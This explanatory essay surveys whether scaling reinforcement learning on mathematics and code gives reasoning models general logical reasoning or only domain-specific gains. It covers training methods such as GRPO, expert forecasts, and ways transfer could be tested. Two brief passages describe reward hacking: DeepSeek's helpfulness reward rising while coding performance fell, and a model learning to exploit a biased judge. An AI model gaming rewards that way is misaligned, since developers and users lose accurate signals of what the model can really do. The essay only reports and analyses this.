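# Does scaling reasoning models produce general logical reasoning or only gains in the domains they are trained on?

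## How reasoning models are trained, and the question of transfer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps toward an answer) before it answers. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025 and published an account of how it had trained the model. Both models beat their predecessors by wide margins in competition mathematics and programming. Much of their training had also been in mathematics and programming.

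Researchers disagree about how widely the gains from more of this training will apply. It might produce a model that reasons well about almost any logical task, or skills that carry over in part and need further training in each new field. The gains might also stay close to the fields the training problems came from.

### From base model to reasoning model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. They then usually add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate written example solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning with one formula. In all three, each update raises or lowers the probability of particular tokens, and a coefficient scales the change. In pretraining and SFT,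 the coefficient is 1 for every token, whatever its quality. In reinforcement learning, it depends on a reward and can be negative, so training makes some of the model's own outputs more likely and others less likely.

Chatbot developers had long taken the reward from a second model trained on human preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that model with a simple check of whether the answer is right, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier is whatever does the checking, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests or a proof checker.

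The simplest published example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of R1 that skipped the imitation stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step. A program compared final answers in mathematics with reference answers and ran submitted code against test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. Each step then made the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

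How strongly each attempt counts depends on the others. DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO drops that network and uses the other attempts at the same question as the yardstick. The weight on attempt *i*, its advantage, is

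Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If a model makes eight attempts at one problem and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, computed over all eight as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), is about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58, so the eight values sum to zero. If only one attempt had succeeded, it would have received about +2.65 and each of the seven failures about −0.38, so a rare success is weighted more heavily than a common one.

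If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with uniform scores contributes almost nothing to the update. Under this scheme, the model therefore learns nothing from problems it always fails, which matters to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds skills or selects among existing ones. Variants still compare attempts within the group but change the details. *VERPO* (2026), for instance, subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the example.

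The algorithm also limits how far training moves the model. It clips the update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the model produced the attempt, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, which let the model move far from its starting point.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces whatever successful attempts have in common, which can include both a trick for one type of equation and a habit of checking one's work. During training, R1-Zero's responses grew longer and came to include more reflection and exploration of alternative approaches. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner lists tactics that ought to be useful well beyond mathematics, such as noticing a mistake and backtracking, or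 breaking a problem into parts. The hope for general reasoning rests largely on habits like these, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement they account for.

### Why mathematics and code came first

In Toner's account, developers started with mathematics and programming mainly because a computer can grade the answers. If people have to grade every attempt, the developer's grading budget limits the number of attempts, and harder tasks need scarcer, more expensive graders. With automatic grading, the limit is computing power. Step-by-step work also helps in both fields, and coding is commercially valuable.

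A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to grade. Toner's example is whether a certain reaction pathway will yield a certain substance, which someone has to run an experiment to find out. Conversely, a poem that must satisfy fixed constraints has no single right answer, but it is quick to check whether a given poem meets them.

DeepSeek chose training data for R1 largely by how easily the answers could be checked. The reasoning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 in logic. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it was difficult to determine whether they were correct. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where each evaluation takes a long time, and reported no large improvement there over the company's earlier model. They had no reliable rule for scoring writing.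 When they used a learned reward model to judge helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell, a case of reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better).

Developers have since widened the range of training tasks well beyond the original mathematics and code, according to a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The article describes reinforcement learning environments as central to training at the leading companies. An environment is a set of tasks with a setting for the model to act in and a way to score the result. The article cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

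### Training compute, inference compute and Pass@N

"Scaling" a reasoning model can mean increasing its training compute, which is used once to change the model, or its inference compute, which the finished model uses every time it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed o1's accuracy on the AIME rising smoothly with both.

At the time, the reinforcement learning stage was cheap. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* quotes an estimate of about $1 million for R1, compared with the tens of millions that leading companies often spent on pretraining one model. DeepSeek itself reported 147,000 GPU hours, or about $294,000 at the rental price it assumed. In a January 2025 essay cited in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was spending little on this stage. The early forecasts about transfer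 were therefore made before anyone had scaled this stage very far.

A model can use inference compute in two ways, by writing a longer chain of thought or by attempting the problem many times and having some procedure pick one answer. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt per problem, 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.

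The effects of training compute and inference compute are hard to separate in practice. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length partway through R1-Zero's training, performance and response length both jumped. A model that writes far more tokens than its base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has had more training and also uses more compute per answer, so comparing the two models measures the combined effect.

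For repeated attempts there is a standard measure. Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The probability that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability of at least one success is

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) uses *p* = 0.04 as an illustration, which gives a Pass@1 of 4%, a Pass@10 of about 34% and a Pass@100 of about 98%. If *p* is zero, Pass@N is zero for every N. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so without a verifier to pick out the correct attempt, the user may not get much of the benefit.

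Across a whole benchmark, Pass@N is the average of the values for the separate problems, so one model can score higher with a single attempt and another with many, a pattern that recurs throughout the debate. The same paper imagines two sets of three problems, one with success probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the other with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first set has the better Pass@1, 53% against 13%. At 100 attempts the order reverses, to roughly 70% against nearly 100%, because one problem in the first set is still unlikely to be solved. If the second set describes a base model and the first describes the same model after training, the training has made the model much more reliable but also, in a sense, narrower. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole curve, from 1 attempt to 256.

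Researchers have to estimate *p*, and putting the observed success rate straight into the formula gives results that are too low on average. The usual remedy, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is to draw *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *N*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of *N* from the *n* contains at least one correct attempt. Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula makes Pass@N look too high, because it treats a mixture of easy and hopeless problems as if all were of middling difficulty. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that, with enough very hard problems in the mixture, each further halving of the failure rate requires at least doubling the total number of attempts.

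### What counts as transfer

Transfer is a change in performance in one domain caused by training in another, so what counts as transfer depends on how domains are defined. *DeepSeekMath* describes training on two sets of English mathematics problems and calls all other benchmarks "out-of-domain", including Chinese school mathematics, where accuracy on one test rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. The term "domain" is more useful for a family of tasks that share subject matter and method, such as mathematics, coding or law. Under that definition, the Chinese result is an in-domain gain on unfamiliar problems, and an improvement in legal analysis after training on mathematics would be transfer.

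Transfer can also be negative, which is usually called forgetting. The same paper gives an example from a stage of training before any reinforcement learning. A small model trained on code solved 25.0% of the problems in one programming benchmark, but only 12.2% after further training on mathematics alone. Mixing code and mathematics in a single stage avoided the loss.

Between two intermediate versions of R1, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, and the rating in programming contests rose from 1,534 to 1,687. But the score for following instructions barely changed (71.7% to 72.0%), and of two tests of general helpfulness, one score rose slightly and the other fell. This was a single run and the training mixed several domains, so the results show little about transfer between any particular pair of domains.

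### The Barber survey

In the same month that R1 appeared, Chris Barber (2025), in *Will Scaling Reasoning Models Like o3 and R1 Unlock Superhuman Reasoning?*, put the question to researchers and other close observers. Barber asked what reasoning models would show as developers scaled up both training and inference compute, and offered three options:

- A: "Strong general logical reasoning skills that work across most logically-bound tasks"
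- B: partial carry-over to other kinds of logic task, for which a model might still need "domain-specific retraining"
- C: "Minimal generalization"

Thirteen named people answered. They wrote freely and mostly did not pick a letter, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Respondent | Answer in brief | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|
| Ross Taylor, formerly Meta AI | General reasoning fairly soon, if models become good verifiers | A |
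| Teortaxes, independent | Checkable domains first, all domains in a later generation | A |
| Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI | Minimal transfer is wrong, since reasoning is a general skill | A |
| Karthik Narasimhan, Sierra | Some generalisation with retraining | B |
| Steve Newman, co-founder of Google Docs | Some transfer, with special training in each domain | B |
| Shannon Sands, Nous Research | Some transfer to logic puzzles, perhaps more training for distant tasks | B |
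| Xeophon, independent | Some transfer, and more data needed to extend it | B |
| Near, independent | Uneven ability that is easy to extend with data | B |
| Pengfei Liu, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Expert level where feedback is rich; the rest waits on problems and reward signals | B |
| Nathan Lambert, Allen AI | Better on average everywhere, superhuman where verifiers exist | B |
| Jacob Buckman, Manifest AI | Transfer widens with compute and data, to an unknown extent | None |
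| Finbarr Timbers, formerly DeepMind | No evidence yet of general transfer, though it is very plausible | None |
| Gwern Branwen, independent | Depends on the data; less transfer the more training concentrates on a few domains | None |

On this reading, three people leaned towards A, seven leaned towards B, and three gave answers that fit no option. Nobody flatly chose C. Branwen and Timbers came closest, one with a conditional prediction and the other with a remark about the evidence so far. The survey is more useful for showing the range of positions, since thirteen answers cannot measure expert opinion when Barber gave no method for choosing the respondents, and a two-sentence answer leaves much open.

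Barber summarised the respondents as expecting generalisation in every logical domain for which somebody can build a verifier, with a trend towards broad transfer later. But developers can train directly on any such domain, so good performance there would not require transfer. Besiroglu sensibly suggested asking for experiments whose results would differ depending on whether transfer is weak or strong.

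### Breadth of training or transfer

Toner separates the two routes by asking where else, beyond mathematics and coding, a computer can grade answers to hard problems, and how much gains in the graded areas spill over into other tasks. If computers can grade answers in many more domains, developers can train at large scale in those domains, though they would not have to if the spillover is large enough.

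Training breadth (the number and variety of domains and environments a model was trained on) and transfer could each produce a model that does well at almost everything, and the two may look the same from outside. Toner's example is OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks made for the purpose, but not how much. Perhaps the company had found a way to grade research automatically and trained on a great deal of it, which would be training breadth. Or perhaps a model already strong in mathematics and code needed only a little extra training, which would be transfer. The product's good reviews are compatible with both explanations.

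Whether gains come from training on many domains or from transfer between them may not matter to users, but it is central to forecasting. If they come from broad training, models should improve roughly only in domains that have graders, and domains with slow or disputed feedback will lag until somebody builds training environments for them. If they come from transfer, those domains should improve anyway. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the high scores of a model whose training data is undisclosed. A cleaner test is to train a known base model in one domain and compare its performance in another before and after.

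### Three meanings of "general logical reasoning"

Barber's option A leaves "logical reasoning" undefined, and people use the phrase for at least three abilities.

In its narrowest sense, general logical reasoning means solving formal logic puzzles. In a Zebra puzzle, for example, the solver uses a list of clues about neighbouring houses to work out who lives in each one. Developers train on such puzzles because they are easy to generate and grade, and DeepSeek lists Zebra puzzles among the logic problems it used for R1. A high score by R1 on these puzzles is therefore an in-domain result, even if the skill looks general.

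Option A refers to a wider ability, success at any "logically-bound" task. This most naturally means any task where the answer must follow from stated facts and rules, such as finding a bug, applying a statute to a case or planning a route under constraints. Most of these tasks also require knowledge. A model may misapply a statute because it draws a bad inference or because it does not know the law, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

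In the strictest sense, general logical reasoning means following logical form whatever the content. The argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid. The flaw becomes obvious if "roses" is replaced with "dogs", though the form is the same. Someone who reasons by form rejects both versions for the same reason. Researchers can test for this by keeping a problem's structure fixed, changing its wording, names or plausibility, and checking whether accuracy drops. A model could show such a drop and still be excellent at finding bugs, just as a good programmer can be fooled by the argument about roses.

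## The case for broad general reasoning

People who expect scaling to produce something like general logical reasoning disagree about how it will happen. Some think that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code already teaches skills that apply almost anywhere. Others expect generality to come later, once models can grade work in fields that have no answer key, once developers train them in thousands of environments, or once AI systems invent better ways to train AI. Each route rests on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

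### Skills that apply everywhere

In Barber's survey, Tamay Besiroglu called reasoning a general skill and gave planning as an example. Spelled out, the argument has three premises. First, most demanding tasks call for planning, breaking a problem into parts, checking the work and abandoning an approach that fails. Second, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code makes a model better at these skills. Third, a model that has learned the skills there will use them on other material.

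Few people would dispute the first premise, and the growth of reflection in R1-Zero's responses gives the second some support. The argument depends mostly on the third. Toner supports it with a 2022 finding, from before reasoning models existed, that models trained heavily on code beat text models on reasoning problems, even when the problems were in ordinary English. Training on code did improve reasoning outside code in that case, but the improvement came from pretraining, which exposes a model to far more varied material than reinforcement learning does.

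The main objection, from Gwern Branwen, is that models trained ever more heavily on a few domains become ultra-specialised. The training method makes this plausible, since it also reinforces habits that are useful in only one field. For example, substituting a solution back into the equation helps in algebra but not in judging whether a witness is reliable.

Xeophon, another respondent, gave the counterexample that R1 wrote better and more creative stories than V3, the model it was built on. But DeepSeek had also trained R1 for general helpfulness, so we can't tell from the stories how much the mathematics training contributed. Besiroglu seems to have been less optimistic about the evidence than the survey answer implies. Five months later, Besiroglu co-wrote an essay that called the results of current reinforcement learning brittle. The two statements are compatible, since a skill can be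 general in principle even if current training teaches only a narrow version of it.

### Chain of thought as a general tool

In *Why reasoning models will generalize*, published in Interconnects in January 2025, Nathan Lambert based his argument on how language models process information. A language model stores its knowledge in its weights and produces one token at a time, with no internal loop in which to work through a problem. A chain of thought makes up for this by letting the model handle the problem in small pieces, do more computation before the most important tokens, and keep intermediate results in its context window (the text available to it as it writes).

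Nothing in that description is specific to mathematics. Lambert states one assumption, that chain of thought is a natural fit for language models, and infers that training designed to improve it should help in many domains. He also gives a more practical version of the argument, in which the training teaches a model to spend more computation on harder problems. If so, that skill should be useful for almost any task whose difficulty varies.

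Lambert expected that over the following three years, peak performance would clearly improve in many fields outside the domains with verifiers, while gains on the long tail of other tasks would be smaller and more expensive.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that learning to use a general tool in one domain teaches a model to use it in others. Every profession uses writing, but a course in writing proofs does not teach anyone to draft contracts. Similarly, a model that can detect when an integral needs more work may fail to detect when a contract clause does, because the signs of difficulty are different.

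Lambert answered such doubts with early results. OpenAI had used a method called deliberative alignment to train reasoning models to apply its safety policies, and reported that they generalised well to unfamiliar safety scenarios. Lambert considered safety about as far from mathematics as possible. But OpenAI had trained these models on safety, using a language model to check how the policies applied to their outputs. The unfamiliar scenarios were therefore new problems in a trained domain, and the result is better evidence that a model can serve as a verifier than that mathematical skill transfers. Lambert also noted that R1 ranked at or near the top of leaderboards for creative writing and humour, and of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, where it also judged its own uncertainty best. These results are further from mathematics, but they have the same problem as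 Xeophon's stories.

### Models that can grade other fields

Ross Taylor's forecast of general reasoning depended on models becoming good verifiers across domains. The argument assumes that recognising good work is easier than producing it. Toner, for example, says she is a terrible designer but can tell a high-quality logo from an amateur one. If a model can judge a legal analysis better than it can write one, its judgements can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning in law, without an answer key.

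In Teortaxes's more detailed account, training first on naturally checkable problems produces models that are strong at coding. Developers combine that ability with general knowledge and tools to build verifiers for other fields. Models trained against those verifiers learn more general patterns of sound reasoning, and the next generation can then produce good reasoning data for every domain. Lambert expected a similar cycle, in which better models make better judges, which in turn help produce better models.

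This route needs much less transfer than Besiroglu's. The model will practice writing legal analysis directly, so that skill does not have to emerge from mathematics. Only the ability to judge has to carry over. For Branwen, the practical question was how cheaply developers could set up a verifier or judge for each new domain.

Toner objects that nothing guarantees a model's verdict will track what people care about, whether that is the truth about a chemical reaction or an expert's opinion of a brief. The harm depends on whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a model answers 5% of hard questions correctly, and a judge approves 90% of correct answers and a random 10% of wrong ones. About two thirds of the approved answers are then wrong. Training would still push the model toward correct answers on average, because a correct answer is nine times as likely to earn the reward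 as a wrong one. But if the judge makes systematic mistakes, such as approving anything with confident citations, the model can learn the pattern and earn the reward every time. DeepSeek had this kind of problem with R1's helpfulness reward.

Taylor replied that verification would also come to depend on inference compute, with longer checking giving a more accurate signal. The verifiers would need checking too. Taylor suspected that many agents would check one another's work, somewhat as researchers do, but was not sure in January 2025 that models were good enough for this. More checking reduces careless mistakes but does less to correct biases that all the agents share, and copies of one model are likely to share many.

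Some AI optimists expect less progress on tasks that are hard to verify, or are less certain of it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, looks forward to a world in which AI solves anything people can measure, and therefore expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes Dario Amodei as 90% sure of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main remaining uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

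### Thousands of environments

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a different case in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They first concede that the abilities models gained from reinforcement learning generalised poorly and deteriorated quickly outside the settings used in training, which they attribute to the small number of training environments. All three work at Mechanize, which sells reinforcement learning environments to AI developers, so the company stands to gain if developers accept this diagnosis.

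Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is at the stage language models were at before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, developers pretrained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 had seen so much varied text that it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and it often beat models fine-tuned for that task. Barnett and colleagues predict that reinforcement learning across thousands of diverse environments would similarly produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

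They measure the shortfall by how long people would need to do the same tasks. They estimate that R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Raising the compute a thousandfold, to about the level of a leading model's pretraining, would require some 6,000 years of tasks if everything else stayed the same, and they settle on 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude. They estimate that building Windows Server 2008 or GTA V took about as much human effort. However, the starting figure looks too high. DeepSeek's account lists about 80,000 reasoning problems for R1's reinforcement learning, which would take less than one year at five minutes each and bring the extrapolation below 1,000 years. The programme would therefore require less work than they thought, but this does not affect the claim that variety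 produces generality.

To get enough tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training". A model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically, so a computer can grade the result by comparing the two programs. These could range from small command-line tools to websites, professional software and games. They expect this to train careful reading, exact execution, recovery from earlier mistakes and persistence over work that would take a person months.

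But all of these tasks are software tasks, whereas GPT-3's training text covered nearly everything people write about. Ten thousand programs to copy would provide many environments within one domain. The essay partly concedes this, expressing doubt that replication training would produce competent managers or planners outside software and presenting it as a bridge to some later method. The proposal therefore falls short of the variety that the analogy requires.

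In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, objected to developers building environments to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argued that this preparation would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that human-level general AI was not close if they were not. People do not rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. The GPT-3 analogy suggests an answer, since GPT-3 also needed an enormous corpus before it could learn from a handful of examples. Heavy preparation is consistent with the finished model being either general or narrow, so developers' spending on environments cannot show which it will be.

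### What practitioners reported in 2026

Lambert had predicted "ample evidence" of generalisation by the end of 2025 but set no threshold for what would count. In his December essay, Patel, a well-informed observer, still read the year's developments the other way. Nine months later, people who train models said they had seen such generalisation.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle might still prevent superintelligence from arriving by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, described a scenario in which AI is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but this ability never carries over to real work. He thought this unlikely, partly because models were already generalising from reinforcement learning in practice. John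 Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed that this was the scenario to worry about. He said that models still fell short in judgement and could not check themselves well enough, which counts against the argument that models will become the verifiers.

Later in the conversation, according to the translated transcript in Zhang's (张) *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), Schulman says that the most important advances tend to be kinds of generalisation nobody had reason to expect. One example is the carry-over from verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones. Schulman is well placed to know, and the case for general reasoning depends on this kind of transfer. But he gives no measurements, and he also says that such generalisation is hard to predict.

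The three also discussed why reinforcement learning had worked better than researchers had expected a year earlier. Millidge credited much of this to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers train the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning text. Millidge estimated that this stage takes the model about 80% of the way to its final state. If so, some of the breadth that people attribute to practice on checkable problems may come from that text. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, added that reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, so it preserves a model's general abilities but cannot add much new knowledge. Schulman said that after reinforcement learning, models return to the same themes and character names in their fiction, although Xeophon had seen a gain in that field.

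Schulman forecast that AI would beat the best human experts at all cognitive work in three to four years, Millidge in about five, and O'Neill in five to ten. Millidge expected a long tail of fields to take longer because nobody would allocate the compute to them, though AI could in theory learn them. On that view, developers would still be working through domains one at a time even when AI was close to beating experts at everything.

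### The route through AI research

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason for the change is mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

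*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a follow-up published eleven days later, calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor (Patel, 2026), so Patel has not adopted the view that reasoning transfers. Epoch AI had used the same example in early 2025, when it predicted that reasoning models would become superhuman at problems with easy-to-check answers while professional video editing lagged well behind. Patel's evidence about present models therefore fits Epoch AI's narrower forecast.

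His case for generality rests on automated research. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that models already do well, because it has many well-defined problems with measurable results and rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Models that are narrowly excellent at this work would discover better learning methods, which tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for text and images of all kinds. Patel makes the same claim for reasoning models, which developers first worked out on school mathematics and simple coding problems. But developers have also trained later models in many more domains, so this history is evidence that the method is general, but doesn't show how well any one model reasons outside the domains it was trained on.

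One objection to Patel's reliance on mathematics is that he had drawn a similar inference before. In *Grant Sanderson*, he recalls asking the mathematics educator whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel grants that Sanderson was right. The objection applies less to Patel's new argument, which needs success in mathematics to predict success in only one other field.

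It is harder to say whether AI research is checkable. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, argued that most of the work is turning vague goals into metrics that a model cannot game, and building the necessary data and environments. Patel replied with candidate metrics, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. On data, he cited a study he had funded of public training corpora and architectures from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects. This is a good answer for pretraining but a less convincing one for reinforcement learning, since in his own December essay Patel quotes Millidge on the billions of dollars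 that developers spend on doctors and other experts to write questions and model answers.

Predicting a GPT-3 moment did not commit Mechanize to Patel's timetable either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

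### What broad transfer would look like

If the skills are general, a model trained only on mathematics and code should improve at applying a statute or planning a route without practicing either, and should keep improving as that training increases. Branwen's view implies that more training on the same few domains will instead widen the gap between those domains and others. Partial transfer would allow some improvement, but not good results without further training.

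If the verifier argument is right, training a model only on checkable problems should make it agree more often with experts about which of two legal analyses is better, even if its own analyses don't improve. To test the argument from breadth, researchers could withhold whole environments from training and see whether a model needs fewer examples to master them as the number of other environments rises. Patel's route implies neither result for today's models, so weak transfer in current experiments would not be evidence against it.

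A commenter in the forum discussion *Is there a ‘generalization barrier’ between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks* suggested quantifying the disagreement by how many times more training samples a developer needs from outside a domain than from inside it to get the same effect. The commenter guessed three to ten for tasks as close as solving olympiad problems and judging which of two proofs is clearer. The ratio would not be constant, because returns diminish as training in one narrow domain continues. Even a ratio of ten could be good enough if a mathematics problem costs a few cents and an expert-graded task costs a hundred dollars. Option A requires the ratio to stay low when the two domains are as far apart as mathematics and law.

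## The case for partial transfer with training in each domain

Seven of the thirteen people in Barber's survey leaned toward thinking that training on mathematics and code would give a model a head start in other domains, but that developers would still have to train it in each one. Karthik Narasimhan, Shannon Sands and Steve Newman all gave short answers to this effect. Newman was guessing only about systems that resemble current ones, so a new way of learning could change the answer.

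Pengfei Liu expected expert-level performance wherever feedback is rich. In other domains, Liu thought progress would depend on a supply of problems that require deep thought, and on either clear reward signals or good records of how experts think. Such records are scarce. A law library, for example, holds thousands of judgments but very little about the arguments lawyers tried and dropped.

Toner made the most detailed forecast. Her best guess was that developers would find ways to grade answers automatically in some additional domains, though these would cover a small proportion of what people want AI to do. Training in those domains would build enough general skill for small, hand-made datasets to produce excellent performance across a much wider range of domains. These datasets would contain hundreds or thousands of examples per domain, compared with the roughly 80,000 reasoning problems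 DeepSeek used for R1.

### Which skills carry over

The forecast assumes that a model learns both general tactics and domain-specific knowledge from practice. General tactics, such as backing out of a dead end, work on contract disputes as well as on equations. But a lawyer also has to know the law, what a court will accept as an adequate argument, and when more research is no longer worth the client's money. Training on math problems with an answer key doesn't reward this knowledge, so a model has to learn it from legal work.

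Yann Dubois co-leads a team at OpenAI that works on training after pretraining. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an edited podcast interview from May 2026, he says that transfer depends more on shared skills than on subject matter. A model that is very good at mathematics contests will probably be good at coding contests, because both require the same way of thinking. But a contest problem gives the solver everything they need in a few lines of text. A consultant or financial analyst first has to work out what the client is really asking and then find the information, and even hard contests give a model no practice at this.

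If Dubois is right, "training in each domain" overstates how much training is needed, because a model that has learned to handle vague requests should do better in law, finance and consulting together. He also says that skills can conflict. For example, a model that follows explicit instructions to the letter will edit the wrong file when the user mistypes a filename, whereas a person would probably guess what the user meant. Dubois presents this as his mental model and gives no measurements, but it fits the results of *Breaking Barriers*, an experimental study that found large gains on tasks similar to the training tasks and inconsistent gains elsewhere. It also fits MBZUAI's *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning*, which describes reasoning as a collection of domain-specific skills.

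Ashvin Nair worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI and now leads model development at the coding company Cursor. In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), he said that reinforcement learning can make a model the best in the world at the tasks it trains on, but generalises only to some extent beyond them. He concluded that developers who rely on it have to bring economically useful tasks into the training data.

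By 2026, several developers had organised their training by domain. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* describes how the developer first trains a specialist model for each domain, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A single student model then makes its own attempts at problems from all the domains, and each update moves its token probabilities toward those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists for its V4 model.

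In his notes for the episode, Nathan Lambert gives two reasons to train specialist models separately. The first is that when developers mix mathematics, code and multi-step work with tools in one reinforcement learning run, gains in one area eventually lead to losses in another. Such conflicts should be rare if practice in every domain mainly strengthened one shared skill. But his second reason is organisational, since different teams can build specialists in parallel. And Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 jointly on coding, vision and other tasks, so not every developer has to separate them.

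### Domains that nobody can replay

Toner's forecast assumes that developers can build a useful dataset for each domain they care about. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argued in June 2026 that for many domains they cannot. He starts with a puzzle about computer use, which means operating websites and applications as a person would. Success is easy to check, for example by seeing whether an order went through, yet models had improved at computer use much more slowly than at coding.

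His explanation is that a domain must be "grindable" as well as verifiable. The developer must be able to run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way every time. In coding, a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a program and try to add the same missing feature. If they tried to practice on Amazon's real checkout page, Amazon would detect and block them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an earlier version of this idea from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that an environment must be resettable, efficient enough for many attempts, and rewardable.

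Repetition is important because models learn little from any one attempt, and GRPO needs several attempts to compare. People who build and buy environments told Epoch AI that they wanted at least one success in every 64 or 128 attempts, so a model may fail many times before it has a success to learn from.

To train models in computer use, developers can build replicas of Gmail, Slack and other applications. This is laborious, but Patel expects rapid progress once models can write accurate replicas themselves. He sees no such solution for winning court cases, getting a candidate elected or building a business. The model would have to deal with real judges, voters and customers, then wait months or years for the result. Developers also can't repeat these events with one thing changed, such as a speech in an election, to find out whether it mattered.

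In these domains, AI would have to learn efficiently from scarce experience or transfer skills it learned in environments that developers can replay. Patel treats the second as an open question. He sees a hint against it in Dario Amodei's remark that a model may get worse if its developer trains it on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into this, and he probably is, because Amodei was talking about how much text a model takes in, not how long a plan takes to play out.

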